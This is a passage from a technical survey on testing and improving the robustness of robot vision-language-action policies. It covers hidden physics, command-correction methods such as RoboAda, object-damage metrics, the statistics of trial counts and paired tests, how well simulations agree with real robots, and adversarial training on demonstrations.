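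Average success can hide the effect of a policy's computing delay. *RoboDyna* (2026) reports that average success changed only modestly when the simulation stopped waiting for the policy to compute, although some rollouts went from success to failure or the reverse. If five rollouts in 100 change in each direction, the average stays the same. A tester should therefore run the same starting states with and without the delay and count how many outcomes change. Running the undelayed test twice shows how many change by chance.

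### Physical and visual randomisation compared

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTwin-Phys*, compare physical with visual changes on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They draw 13 physical attributes at random for each rollout and run 100 rollouts per task. They first run a planning program on every scene and discard the scenes in which it fails. They test five policies, of which two are VLA policies (π0.5 and Galaxea-VLA) and three are world action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do.

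| Success rate | Unchanged | Visual and layout changes | Physical changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% |
| FACT | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% |

Visual and layout changes lowered scores by at most 6 points, and the physical ones lowered them by a further 45 to 55. The experiment doesn't show that hidden physics is many times more harmful than changed appearance, because it doesn't isolate hidden physics. The 13 attributes include object mass (an eighth to four times normal), friction, centre of mass and joint damping, which a camera can't record, but also object size, table tilt, table height (up to 8 centimetres lower) and the position and angle of the camera. Changes in table height and camera position greatly lowered scores on their own in the tests described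 earlier, so a large part of the further drop could come from changes the policy could see.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured only the last column themselves. The first two are published results from other evaluations, so differences in set-up may also add to the gap. Their benchmark lets a tester vary the attributes separately, so a run that varied only mass, centre of mass, friction and damping would show how much of the fall is due to hidden physics.

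The effect also varied widely between tasks. Under the physical changes, π0.5 still succeeded in 91% of rollouts when grabbing a roller and 87% when shaking a bottle, but in 2% when moving a can to a pot and none when moving a stapler to a pad.

### Working out how the robot has changed

When a motor weakens, the plan is often still right and only the commands are wrong. The hand should still go to the bottle, for example, but reaching it now takes larger commands. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built RoboAda on this observation. It leaves the policy's weights frozen and adjusts each command before it reaches the robot.

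Suppose the policy plans to move the hand 2 centimetres to the right at each step, but a weakened robot moves it only 1. The camera image taken before the movement does not show the fault, but the robot's own position readings do. After each chunk of actions, RoboAda passes these readings to an inverse-dynamics model, a small network trained on the original robot. The network outputs the command that would have produced the observed motion on the original robot, which here is 1 centimetre. Each step therefore gives a pair of values, the 2 centimetres sent and the 1 centimetre carried out.

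RoboAda then compares three hypotheses for each direction of movement. With $x$ for the command sent and $\nu$ for the command that the motion corresponds to, they are:

- The robot is unchanged, so $\nu = x$.
- The robot scales and shifts every command, so $\nu = ax + b$.
- The shift depends on the robot's state, so $\nu = ax + b(z)$, where $z$ includes the position of the hand and recent commands. This covers a load that appears when the gripper picks something up.

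RoboAda tests each hypothesis on a new pair before using that pair to refit it, so a flexible hypothesis can't gain weight just by fitting noise. In the example, the hypothesis that the robot is unchanged predicts 2 every time and is wrong by 1. The second hypothesis soon settles near $a = 0.5$ and predicts correctly, so its weight rises.

The next command minimises the expected squared difference between the planned and the actual motion. If there is no offset, a planned movement $p$ becomes

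$$x = p \cdot \frac{\sum_m w_m a_m}{\sum_m w_m (a_m^2 + v_m)},$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of hypothesis $m$, $a_m$ its estimate of the gain and $v_m$ the variance of that estimate. If the weights are split equally between an unchanged robot and one known to move half as far, the 2-centimetre plan becomes a command of $2 \times 0.75/0.625 = 2.4$ centimetres. With 90% of the weight on the half-gain robot it becomes 3.4, and with all of it 4. Uncertainty about the gain increases $v_m$ and makes the command smaller. In the experiments, the estimated gain reached its true value after four to six chunks of 16 steps.

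Delay needs separate treatment because scaling a late command does not make it arrive sooner. RoboAda compares commands with motions at different time lags to detect delay. If it finds one, it skips the part of each action chunk that is already out of date.

A simpler correction is to measure the error in one chunk and subtract it from the next. When Lee and colleagues tried this with π0, average success across their simulated faults fell from 41.7% to 23.6%. The half-gain robot shows one way this can fail. After a 2-centimetre command to the right, the hand is 1 centimetre short. If the next command is 2 centimetres to the left, the correction adds 1 centimetre to the right, which leaves a command of 1 centimetre to the left. The robot carries out half of that, so it moves 0.5 centimetres instead of the 1 centimetre it would have moved without the correction.

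### How much the correction recovers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested RoboAda with the same settings on five frozen policies in LIBERO, running 4,400 pairs of rollouts per policy across the eleven changes. The zero-mean noise in the table is random error that averages out over time, as in a trembling arm.

| Success rate, without → with RoboAda | Eleven physical changes | Joint faults | Objects 100 times heavier | Zero-mean noise |
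|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1% → 73.2% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 58.0% → 76.5% | 58.9% → 62.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5% → 51.9% | 25.7% → 46.8% | 55.3% → 64.5% | 51.7% → 54.5% |
| π0 | 28.8% → 55.7% | 38.3% → 61.3% | 60.3% → 73.8% | 46.0% → 54.3% |
| π0.5 | 35.0% → 71.2% | 45.7% → 75.7% | 63.0% → 72.0% | 62.0% → 67.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8% → 62.3% | 33.7% → 66.3% | 58.5% → 75.0% | 45.3% → 53.2% |

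The average under the eleven changes rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. Some of these changes resemble the ones Zhang, Jin and colleagues prepared for. They used imaginary robots with gains from 0.25 to 1.6 and offsets of up to 0.2 to tune how quickly RoboAda adapts, and the test gains of 0.3 and 0.5 and offsets of 0.1 fall inside those ranges. The joint faults, which they adapted from Lee and colleagues, are a better test of how RoboAda handles a fault nobody planned for. Under those faults, the average rose from 36.3% to 65.1%.

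The correction helps little against zero-mean noise because the last error doesn't help predict the next one. Keeping all three hypotheses does prevent the correction from making things worse. With only the second hypothesis, Cosmos Policy's success rate under this noise fell from 58.9% to 50.9%, and with only the third it fell to 31.2%, because the program kept correcting for errors that had already passed. Under the eleven physical changes, either hypothesis alone did about as well as the full method.

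RoboAda raised success by an average of 35 points on a changed robot and lowered it by at most 4 points on an unchanged one. Even with the full 4-point loss, it would raise overall success if the robot spent more than about a tenth of its time in a changed condition.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared RoboAda with seven other adaptation methods on seven of the eleven changes. For Cosmos Policy, the success rate was 33.0% without adaptation, 52.3% with the best competitor (GrBAL, which updates a learned model of the robot's dynamics by gradient steps) and 69.6% with RoboAda. On the unchanged robot, GrBAL lowered the success rate from 95.0% to 81.3%, while RoboAda left it at 95.0%. RoboAda also led on the three other policies, by 12 to 18 points. None of the seven methods was designed for policies that output action chunks, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues wrote all the adapted versions themselves,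 so the original developers might have got better results. GrBAL did better than RoboAda in one of the hardest conditions, friction and gravity error together, with 62.5% against 55.0%.

Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA takes the opposite approach and prepares the policy in advance by training it against harmful action noise. The comparison uses π0 and the kinds of action error from their own evaluation:

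| Success rate of π0 | Frozen | Guo et al.'s RobustVLA | RoboAda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offsets | 43.5% | 56.1% | 83.0% |
| Zero-mean noise | 46.0% | 51.5% | 54.3% |
| One sudden push | 28.5% | 40.8% | 34.8% |

A push lasts about five control steps and ends before RoboAda has a label for most of it. A policy that can recover from an unexpected position helps in this case, and training against noise may teach that skill. Such training helps less with worn joints. In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues' method raised π0.5's average success from 49.1% to 49.8% but lowered π0's from 41.7% to 38.8%. On two real arms, it raised success by 7 to 11 points.

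All of RoboAda's results come from simulation. The best evidence that the general idea works on hardware comes from Lee and colleagues. Their method also compares commands with actual motion, but it uses the difference to update a small set of weights added to the policy. Over four tasks with 25 rollouts each, it raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 76% on a new arm and from 43% to 74% on an arm used for a year. Even the new arm's movements differed from its commands by about a third on average, so new robots may need this kind of correction too.

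### What corrected commands cannot repair

RoboAda can't detect a fault that also corrupts the robot's position readings. If a joint's sensor is off by 2 degrees, the controller turns the joint until the reading matches the command, which leaves the joint 2 degrees from where it should be. The readings look correct, and only the camera images show the error. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use those images by giving the policy a recording of its own failed attempts. On real robots with such sensor errors, success rose from 5.0% to 46.3% with one attempt as context and to 75.0% with up to six. These figures count a run as successful if any of up to six attempts succeeds, and the method assumes that the first failures do no damage.

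The robot also has physical limits. If it carries out 30% of each command, any planned movement larger than 30% of the maximum requires a command outside the allowed range. The hand then needs more steps to cover the distance and may run out of time.

RoboAda never changes the gripper command, so if condensation makes a bottle slippery, it can correct the arm's path but can't tighten the grip.

RoboAda also cannot change the policy's plan. Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined four physical changes with events during the rollout. When the lighting switched, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success from 19.4% to 55.6%. When the target object moved, success rose only from 2.5% to 10.0%, because the policy itself had to find the object again. In other tasks, the right plan depends on the physics. In *PhyDEX*, by Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026), a robot throws objects to a destination, and the right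 throw depends on mass, centre of mass and friction. All the VLA policies they tested had overall success rates below 3%. Supplying the true physical properties helped substantially in the simplest case, where uniform objects were thrown to one fixed place.

Fixed rules can make up for some weaknesses in a plan if they have enough information about the scene. *ActionGround* (Chandra, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that slow the robot's hand near the plate and keep the gripper from closing when it is far from the bowl. These rules raised success on LIBERO's Spatial suite by up to 6 points, but they rely on the exact positions of the objects, which a simulator provides and a real robot would have to estimate.

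### Tasks that succeed and damage the object

In all the success rates so far, a rollout counts as successful if the object ends up in the right place, even if the gripper crushed it on the way. LIBERO can't register the damage because its objects are perfectly rigid. To check for it, Park and colleagues record where the gripper's jaws touch the object during each rollout, and the direction and force of each squeeze. Afterwards, they use a structural simulation of the object, with material properties from published measurements, to compute the force at which each grasp would cause damage. The object counts as damaged if the recorded force exceeds that threshold in any grasp.

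They ran ten public policies in the SimplerEnv simulator, with 12 rollouts for each policy on each object. In the table, a safe success is a completed task with an undamaged object.

| Object | Counts as damaged when | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | A crack starts in the shell | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Cherry tomato | The stress reaches the strength of the skin or flesh | 73.3% | 65.0% |
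| Boiled potato | At least 1% of its volume deforms permanently | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Strawberry | At least 1% of its volume deforms permanently | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Paper cup | Any point of the wall deforms permanently | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Plastic portion cup | Any point of the wall deforms permanently, or the cup collapses | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Average | | 48.3% | 13.5% |

In LIBERO, twelve policies averaged 12.3% success and 1.9% safe success on the same kinds of object. The success rate was low mostly because the tasks were unfamiliar.

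The main cause is that the policies close the gripper almost completely whatever they are holding. Standard training data label the gripper only as open or closed, so the policy has no example of a half-closed grip. In LIBERO, an egg 45 millimetres wide stops each jaw about 22 millimetres short of its target, so the jaw pushes with its full 20 newtons, while a crack typically starts at about 5 newtons. The strong grip that kept changes in friction from affecting the policies therefore also cracks the egg. A gentler grip would have worked, since every grasp that Park and colleagues analysed had a range of closures tight enough to lift the object and loose enough not to damage it.

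The egg criterion is strict. Eggshells broke at 35 to 50 newtons in the compression tests that Park and colleagues used to check their model, so most of the damaged eggs would probably still be in one piece, with only a fine crack. Such a crack is enough to make an egg unfit for sale as a whole egg under American grading rules. The verdicts also depend on the gripper controller. Halving the recorded forces, which roughly approximates a gripper with half the stiffness, raises safe success in SimplerEnv from 13.5% to at most 24.9%, and doubling them lowers it to 3.6%. Replacing a gripper controller could therefore change how many objects the robot damages without changing its success rate. Park and colleagues have not yet checked their damage predictions with a physical robot, and the method covers only squeezing, so a dropped egg doesn't count as damaged.

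They also retrained one policy with gripper labels suited to each object. Safe success rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but ordinary success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%, and no egg stayed intact. The retraining differed from the original training in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the whole change.

Adapting to hidden physics could create a safety problem. A hand that moves half as far as commanded may have a weak motor, or it may be pressing against a person's arm, and the position readings can look much the same in both cases. RoboAda would respond to both with larger commands, which a position controller turns into more force. Zhang, Jin and colleagues limit commands to the normal range, but they report success rates, which don't measure this risk. The owner of the packing table should set a force limit that the adaptation can't override, record the highest contact force in every test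 rollout, and check the bottles for dents as well as count those that reach the tray.

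## Counting trials and carrying simulator results to a real robot

A success rate from a test is only an estimate of the policy's success rate over unlimited rollouts. NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that completes 90% of its rollouts. After 70 rollouts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 80.5% and 95.9%. After 1,030 rollouts, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. A policy that succeeds 80.5% of the time fails almost five times as often as one that succeeds 95.9% of the time, so 70 rollouts may be too few to decide whether a robot can work unattended.

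### How many rollouts a claim needs

Both ranges are 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. The lower end is the true success rate at which 63 or more successes in 70 rollouts would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 63 or fewer would. The exact method also works when every rollout succeeds, unlike the simplest "plus or minus" formula. For 20 successes in 20 rollouts, that formula gives 100% with no margin, while the exact lower limit is 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

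Researchers often run even fewer trials on real robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that ten per condition was the most common number. With ten trials, the margin of error near a 50% success rate is about 30 percentage points either way (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, *RoboLab*, 2026).

Safety claims usually concern rare failures. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$, this chance drops below 5% at 299 rollouts, so about 300 rollouts without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The same claim takes 473 rollouts if one fails and 628 if two fail. More generally, after $n$ rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 rollouts would need about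 30,000 rollouts without a failure, or 500 hours at a minute each.

The claim applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. At the packing table, the sun is low for 2% of the working time, so about six of 299 randomly timed rollouts would happen then. A policy that fails half its rollouts in low sun and none at other times has an overall failure rate of 1%, and it would pass the test one time in 20. To claim a failure rate below 1% in low sun, the owner needs about 300 failure-free rollouts in that light.

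The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent. *Physical AI* warns that real trials can be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation. For example, 300 rollouts from one afternoon share the same camera alignment, so they don't show how the policy performs after someone knocks the camera.

### More settings or more repeats

A tester with time for 100 rollouts can try 100 different settings once each or ten settings ten times each. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, work out how much the choice matters. They split the variance of a measured success rate into the difference in difficulty between settings, $\sigma^2$, and the luck of single trials, $B$. With $K$ settings and $J$ repeats of each,

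$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K}.$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. However often the tester repeats ten settings, the result still depends on which ten they were.

Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and $B$ is 0.17. The table gives the standard error, and the margin at 95% confidence is a little under twice that. The last two columns are for the difference between two such policies.

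| 100 rollouts per policy | One policy | Difference, separate settings | Difference, shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 settings, once each | 4.6 points | 6.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 settings, ten times each | 7.5 points | 10.7 points | 5.8 points |

Testing both policies in the same settings removes $\sigma^2$ from the comparison, because a hard setting lowers both policies' scores. The formula assumes that both scores drop equally, which may not hold if one policy has a wrist camera and the other doesn't.

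If developers know a fixed list of shared settings, they can tune their policy to it, and the score then no longer measures how the policy copes with new conditions. Gläßer and colleagues therefore generate settings from a random seed at test time. Two laboratories can rebuild the same scene from the seed, but nobody can tune a policy to it beforehand.

### Paired tests

Many questions about robustness are comparisons, such as whether a new lamp makes the policy worse. Answering them takes many rollouts when the two sides of the comparison start from separate states. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 rollouts per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

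A paired test runs both conditions from the same starting states. Suppose a policy is run from 100 states under an old lamp and a new one. It succeeds under both lamps from 60 states, fails under both from 20, succeeds only under the old lamp from 15, and succeeds only under the new one from 5. McNemar's test uses only the 20 states where the outcomes differ. If the lamp made no difference, each of these states would be equally likely to favor either lamp, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. An unpaired test of the same success rates, 75% and 65%, gives a probability of about 12%, too high for most people to call the difference real.

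The number of trials that pairing saves depends on how often the outcomes within a pair differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. The 30% is an assumption, and real policies can be less consistent.

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the unchanged π0.5 policy three times from each starting state in four simulated tasks. The three outcomes were not all the same for 39% to 60% of the states, depending on the task. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences came entirely from the random noise with which π0.5 begins each action chunk.

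This noise can make a useless fix look effective. Sheng and colleagues tested a program that briefly takes over when the arm seems stuck. On one task, 63.5% of the rollouts that had failed without the program succeeded when rerun with it, but 43.2% also succeeded when rerun without it. Anyone who tests a fix only on recorded failures should therefore also rerun the unfixed policy on them.

Success rates also drifted between sessions. Sheng and colleagues launched the same test eleven times with identical code, and the base success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points. If the rollouts were independent, chance would produce a range of about 9 points. They didn't find the cause. Alternating the two conditions within one session is safer than comparing results from different sessions.

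### False discoveries in a search

A search for harmful conditions tries many settings and reports the worst one, which is partly the unluckiest one. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time under every lamp position, and a tester runs ten rollouts at each of 50 positions. At any one position, the chance of four or more failures is 1.28%. The chance that at least one of the 50 positions shows four or more is

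$$1 - (1 - 0.0128)^{50} \approx 47\%.$$

Nearly half of such searches would find a lamp position with a measured failure rate of 40% or higher, even though the true failure rate is the same at every position.

The remedy is to fix a number of fresh rollouts in advance, run them at the chosen setting, and leave the search's rollouts out of the estimate. If 100 fresh rollouts include 10 failures, the exact interval for the failure rate is 4.9% to 17.6%, and the original 40% was luck. If they include 40 failures, the interval is 30.3% to 50.3%, and the search found a real weakness.

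Each new rollout in a simulator needs new random seeds. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed the seed for the policy's noise, all three repeats from each of 100 starting states gave the same result. If a rollout hits a one-in-a-thousand failure, repeating it with the same seeds would reproduce the failure every time and make it look certain.

Testers can also require stronger evidence from the start. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. If only one of 50 settings stands out, its result must have a probability of at most 0.05/50, or 0.1%, of arising by chance. Against a known failure rate of 10%, that takes six failures in ten rollouts instead of four. The correction reduces false alarms, but the measured failure rate is still exaggerated because the tester picked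 it for being high, so the tester needs new rollouts to estimate it accurately.

The same selection effect inflates good results. In early tests on all four tasks, the program that Sheng and colleagues studied raised success by 6.9 points. With the same configuration and new starting states, the gain fell to 3.9 points.

### Why the average is not enough

When Higham and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus variants of the Spatial suite, it completed 91.1% of rollouts under changed light but 21.1% from new starting poses. Its average over the seven kinds of change was 67.9%. That average would still go up if success fell to zero for starting poses and rose by 5 points for each of the other six kinds of change.

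A report should give each kind of change its own success rate and interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 40 rollouts per kind of change to rank them by severity, and 101 rollouts with a particular change and 101 without it before claiming that the change does harm. The lowest success rate in such a list may be low partly by chance, because it was singled out for being the lowest, so the tester should measure it again if it rests on few rollouts.

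### Agreement between simulation and reality

Simulated rollouts are easy to run, but running more of them only narrows the uncertainty interval around the simulated success rate, which can be far from the real one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that completed a task in 6 of 50 simulated rollouts and in 47 of 50 on the real arm.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real arm on nine matched tabletop tasks. The tasks include picking and placing, rotating objects, and opening and closing things. The researchers tested five policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T) under four kinds of change:

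- Vision changes alter the blur, the contrast and the light.
- Layout changes move the objects.
- Language changes reword the instruction.
- Behaviour changes replace the object the robot has to handle with an unfamiliar one.

Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 simulated and 5 real rollouts, for totals of 11,800 and 1,115.

The main measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation between the policies' rankings in simulation and on the real robot. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

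| Rank correlation with the real robot | Vision | Layout | Language | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

REALM, which has high-fidelity graphics and closely matched robot control, agreed best with the real-robot results on average. For vision, the category that includes lighting, SIMPLER did slightly better, and VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies was unrelated to the real one. These figures are rough because two random rankings of five policies have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and each real success rate comes from only about 45 rollouts, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

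Rank correlation treats all ranking mistakes alike, although swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. The study therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation. This is the largest gap in real success rate between a policy and any other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, averaged over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time on the real robot. If the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 5, 5 and 0 points, an average of 3.3. If it ranks the worst policy first and the best second, the average is 38. REALM's mean maximum rank violation was 3.0 points, compared with 6.0 for VLA-Arena and 12.8 for SIMPLER.

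Another measure, perturbation sensitivity, shows whether the same kinds of change do the most harm in simulation and on the real robot. For each policy, the least harmful kind of change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1, with the others in between. On the real robot, the averages were 0.01 for vision, 0.24 for language, 0.68 for layout and 1.00 for unfamiliar objects. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes were the most harmful. One kind of change always scores 0, however much damage it does, so changes in light may still have done harm despite the low vision score.

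Lightly fine-tuning the policies on demonstrations recorded in the REALM simulator gave the largest measured improvement. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and the average error in sensitivity fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the sensitivities matched the real robot less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies began to memorise the simulated tasks. Ten was chosen because it gave the best agreement with real results, so the gain might be smaller for a new set of policies. The fine-tuned weights also differ from the ones a buyer would install, and some policies did worse on some tasks after fine-tuning.

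REALM's original layout test moved only irrelevant objects, which a policy with a memorised movement can ignore, so the researchers moved the target as well. To check whether mismatched objects caused the disagreements, they also replaced a banana with five other foods in one task. Success rates changed but the ranking of the policies didn't, which suggests that the simulator matters more than the exact object, though one task is weak evidence.

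A simulator that is wrong by a predictable amount can still reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes SureSim, a method that runs a small number of scenes both in simulation and on the robot, then uses the difference in results to correct the estimate from a much larger simulated test. Suppose a policy completes 82% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In 60 scenes run both ways, it completes 80% in simulation and 65% on the robot, a difference of 15 points. The corrected estimate is 82 − 15 = 67%, and its confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the 15-point correction.

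In tests with π0 and a smaller policy, the method reduced the number of hardware trials by 20% to 25%. It saves no trials when simulated and real outcomes are nearly unrelated, because the correction is then as uncertain as a direct measurement. The correction also applies only to the conditions in the paired scenes, so one measured under ceiling lamps can't be used when the robot is lit by low sun.

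Sequential tests also save real trials, because they let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking after every rollout and stopping at the first significant result produces many false alarms. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to graded scores, which give partial credit for tasks the robot nearly finishes. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing the same difference took 18 trials with graded scores and 80 with success and failure alone.

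### Lighting and texture in RoboLab and VLA-REPLICA

In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues take policies fine-tuned on real robot recordings, run them in a simulator with realistic graphics, and vary the lighting and textures in two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. Most LIBERO experiments instead test a policy in the simulator it was trained in.

| Success rate | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
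| Coloured light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| New background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| New table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%. The results for π0.5 support this, but those for π0 clearly do not. The table has no row for the same tasks under ordinary light, so it is unclear how much of π0's failure is due to the lighting. The round percentages suggest that some cells are based on only ten rollouts. If so, even a score of 100% is compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

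Policies ranked in the same order on RoboLab's full set of 120 tasks as on RoboArena, a real-world benchmark. But the comparison covered only four policies, and two random rankings of four would match one time in 24. It also used overall scores, so it doesn't show that simulated shadows affect a policy the way real ones do.

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps real lighting constant so that laboratories can compare results. The robot works inside a photographic light box 32 inches wide, with three LED panels at about 5,600 kelvin, a diffuser and a white background. A printed marker and an overlay of reference images help users align the cameras and place the objects. The whole setup costs about $1,050.

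A newcomer built a second copy of the box at another site, and four policies were about as successful there as on the original. They averaged 48% on the copy and 49% on the original for familiar tasks, and 50% and 55% for tasks with new colours or shapes. Each policy ran each task five times, for a total of 100 familiar-task and 60 new-task rollouts per site, so the comparison could have missed differences of up to about 14 and 18 points respectively. The benchmark doesn't vary the lighting, so a high score isn't evidence that a policy can handle lighting changes. But the box would be a good starting point for testing this, because a tester could change one lamp and know that little else had changed.

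### When successful rollouts get worse

A policy can keep its success rate under changed conditions and still move more slowly, jerk the arm or drop things and pick them up again. Higham and colleagues measured this by comparing successful rollouts on LIBERO-Plus variants with successful rollouts on the unchanged tasks. The table shows the median changes over ten tasks for two policies on the Spatial suite, where both completed about 99% of the unchanged tasks.

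| | Success | Duration | Jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, light | 98.6% | +5.4% | −3.1% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, texture | 97.1% | +10.3% | −1.6% | +26.4% |
| π0.5, camera | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt, light | 97.4% | +1.0% | −0.8% | +1.0% |
| VLANeXt, texture | 95.2% | +6.3% | −0.4% | +3.0% |
| VLANeXt, camera | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, here averaged over the path of the robot's hand. High jerk strains the joints and can unsettle people nearby. Gripper movement is the total distance the gripper opens and closes, so it rises when the robot needs several attempts at a grasp.

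With new background textures, π0.5's success rate fell by less than two points, but its gripper moved about a quarter more, possibly because it missed and tried again. With a changed camera angle, both policies succeeded about 69% of the time, but only π0.5 became much slower and rougher. Changes in lighting had little effect on either policy's movements. Across all policies, suites and changes, larger losses of success tended to come with larger increases in duration, jerk and gripper movement, but the rank correlations were only 0.40 to 0.56, so success rate only partly indicates how the robot moved.

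These figures may understate the harm because they leave out failed rollouts. If new lighting stops the policy from recovering after a missed grasp, those attempts fail and are excluded, so the remaining successes look cleaner. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason successful rollouts sometimes became more alike under changed light. A tester can check this by measuring the failed rollouts too.

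It makes sense to record each rollout's duration, total gripper movement and 95th percentile of jerk, which captures the roughest moments. Path length changed little in these experiments and is less useful. RoboLab also logs dropped objects, collisions and grasps of the wrong object. In one task that NVIDIA describes, a policy put every plastic bottle in the bin as instructed but also put in an orange, an error that a plain success check would miss. These measures supplement the record of contact force, since none of them shows whether an object was crushed.

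On a real robot, small errors in the position readings can cause large errors in the calculated jerk. The calculation takes differences between successive positions three times and, at ten readings a second, multiplies the result by 1,000. An error of one millimetre in a single reading can therefore appear as a jerk of up to 3 metres per second cubed. The tester should smooth the readings before calculating jerk, in the same way for every condition.

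## Training on demonstrations against the worst case

Once tests have shown where a policy fails, the next step is to train it to fail less often. Adversarial training builds the search for failures into the training itself. For every batch of data it takes two steps:

1. With the network fixed, find the small change to the data that raises the loss most.
2. With that change fixed, update the network to lower the loss on the changed data.

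For a network with weights $\theta$, a training example $x$ with correct output $y$, and changes $\delta$ no larger than $r$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Because the maximum is inside the average, each example has its own worst-case change $\delta$, whereas the worst-case loss defined earlier uses a single condition for all the data. Domain randomisation replaces the maximum with a random draw of $\delta$.

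*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) credits Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with the idea, which began in image recognition. In the classical version, the network's own gradients guide the search, so it needs only a few passes through the network. The retraining on harmful lights in *Eva-VLA* has the same two steps, but each search required testing hundreds of settings in a simulator.

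### No simulator in the loop

In a simulator, an adversary can push the robot, and the training data then include what happens next. A recorded demonstration includes only what followed the demonstrator's actual movements. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 10 millimetres to the right and training changes that command to 12 millimetres, there is no image of the gripper 2 millimetres further on, and nobody knows whether the grasp would still have worked.

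A method that uses only recordings must therefore judge whether noise is harmful without running the robot. Guo and colleagues' *RobustVLA* uses the training loss, counting noise as harmful if it makes the network's output fit the demonstration badly. In a supporting comparison, the loss under worst-case noise fell from 0.0686 to 0.0240 while success under action noise rose from 44.5% to 53.3%, with a correlation of −0.95.

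That evidence is rather thin. The two success rates match the averages of the untreated π0 and the finished method, so the data points are probably a handful of trained variants, and four would be enough for the reported significance level. The comparison is also between policies, whereas the method relies on the assumption that, for a single policy, the noise with the highest loss also makes the most rollouts fail.

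### Finding the worst action noise

Flow matching mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and trains the network to output the velocity $u = A - \epsilon$. Guo and colleagues add a disturbance $\delta$ to the demonstrated chunk. This changes both the mixture and the target:

$$\hat{A}^{\tau} = \tau (A+\delta) + (1-\tau)\epsilon = A^\tau + \tau\delta, \qquad \hat{u} = (A + \delta) - \epsilon = u + \delta.$$

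Substituting both into the loss gives the worst disturbance for an observation $o$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.03} \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau + \tau\delta,\, o) - u - \delta \big\|^2.$$

The bound limits the change in each number in the chunk to 0.03, or 1.5% of an action's full range.

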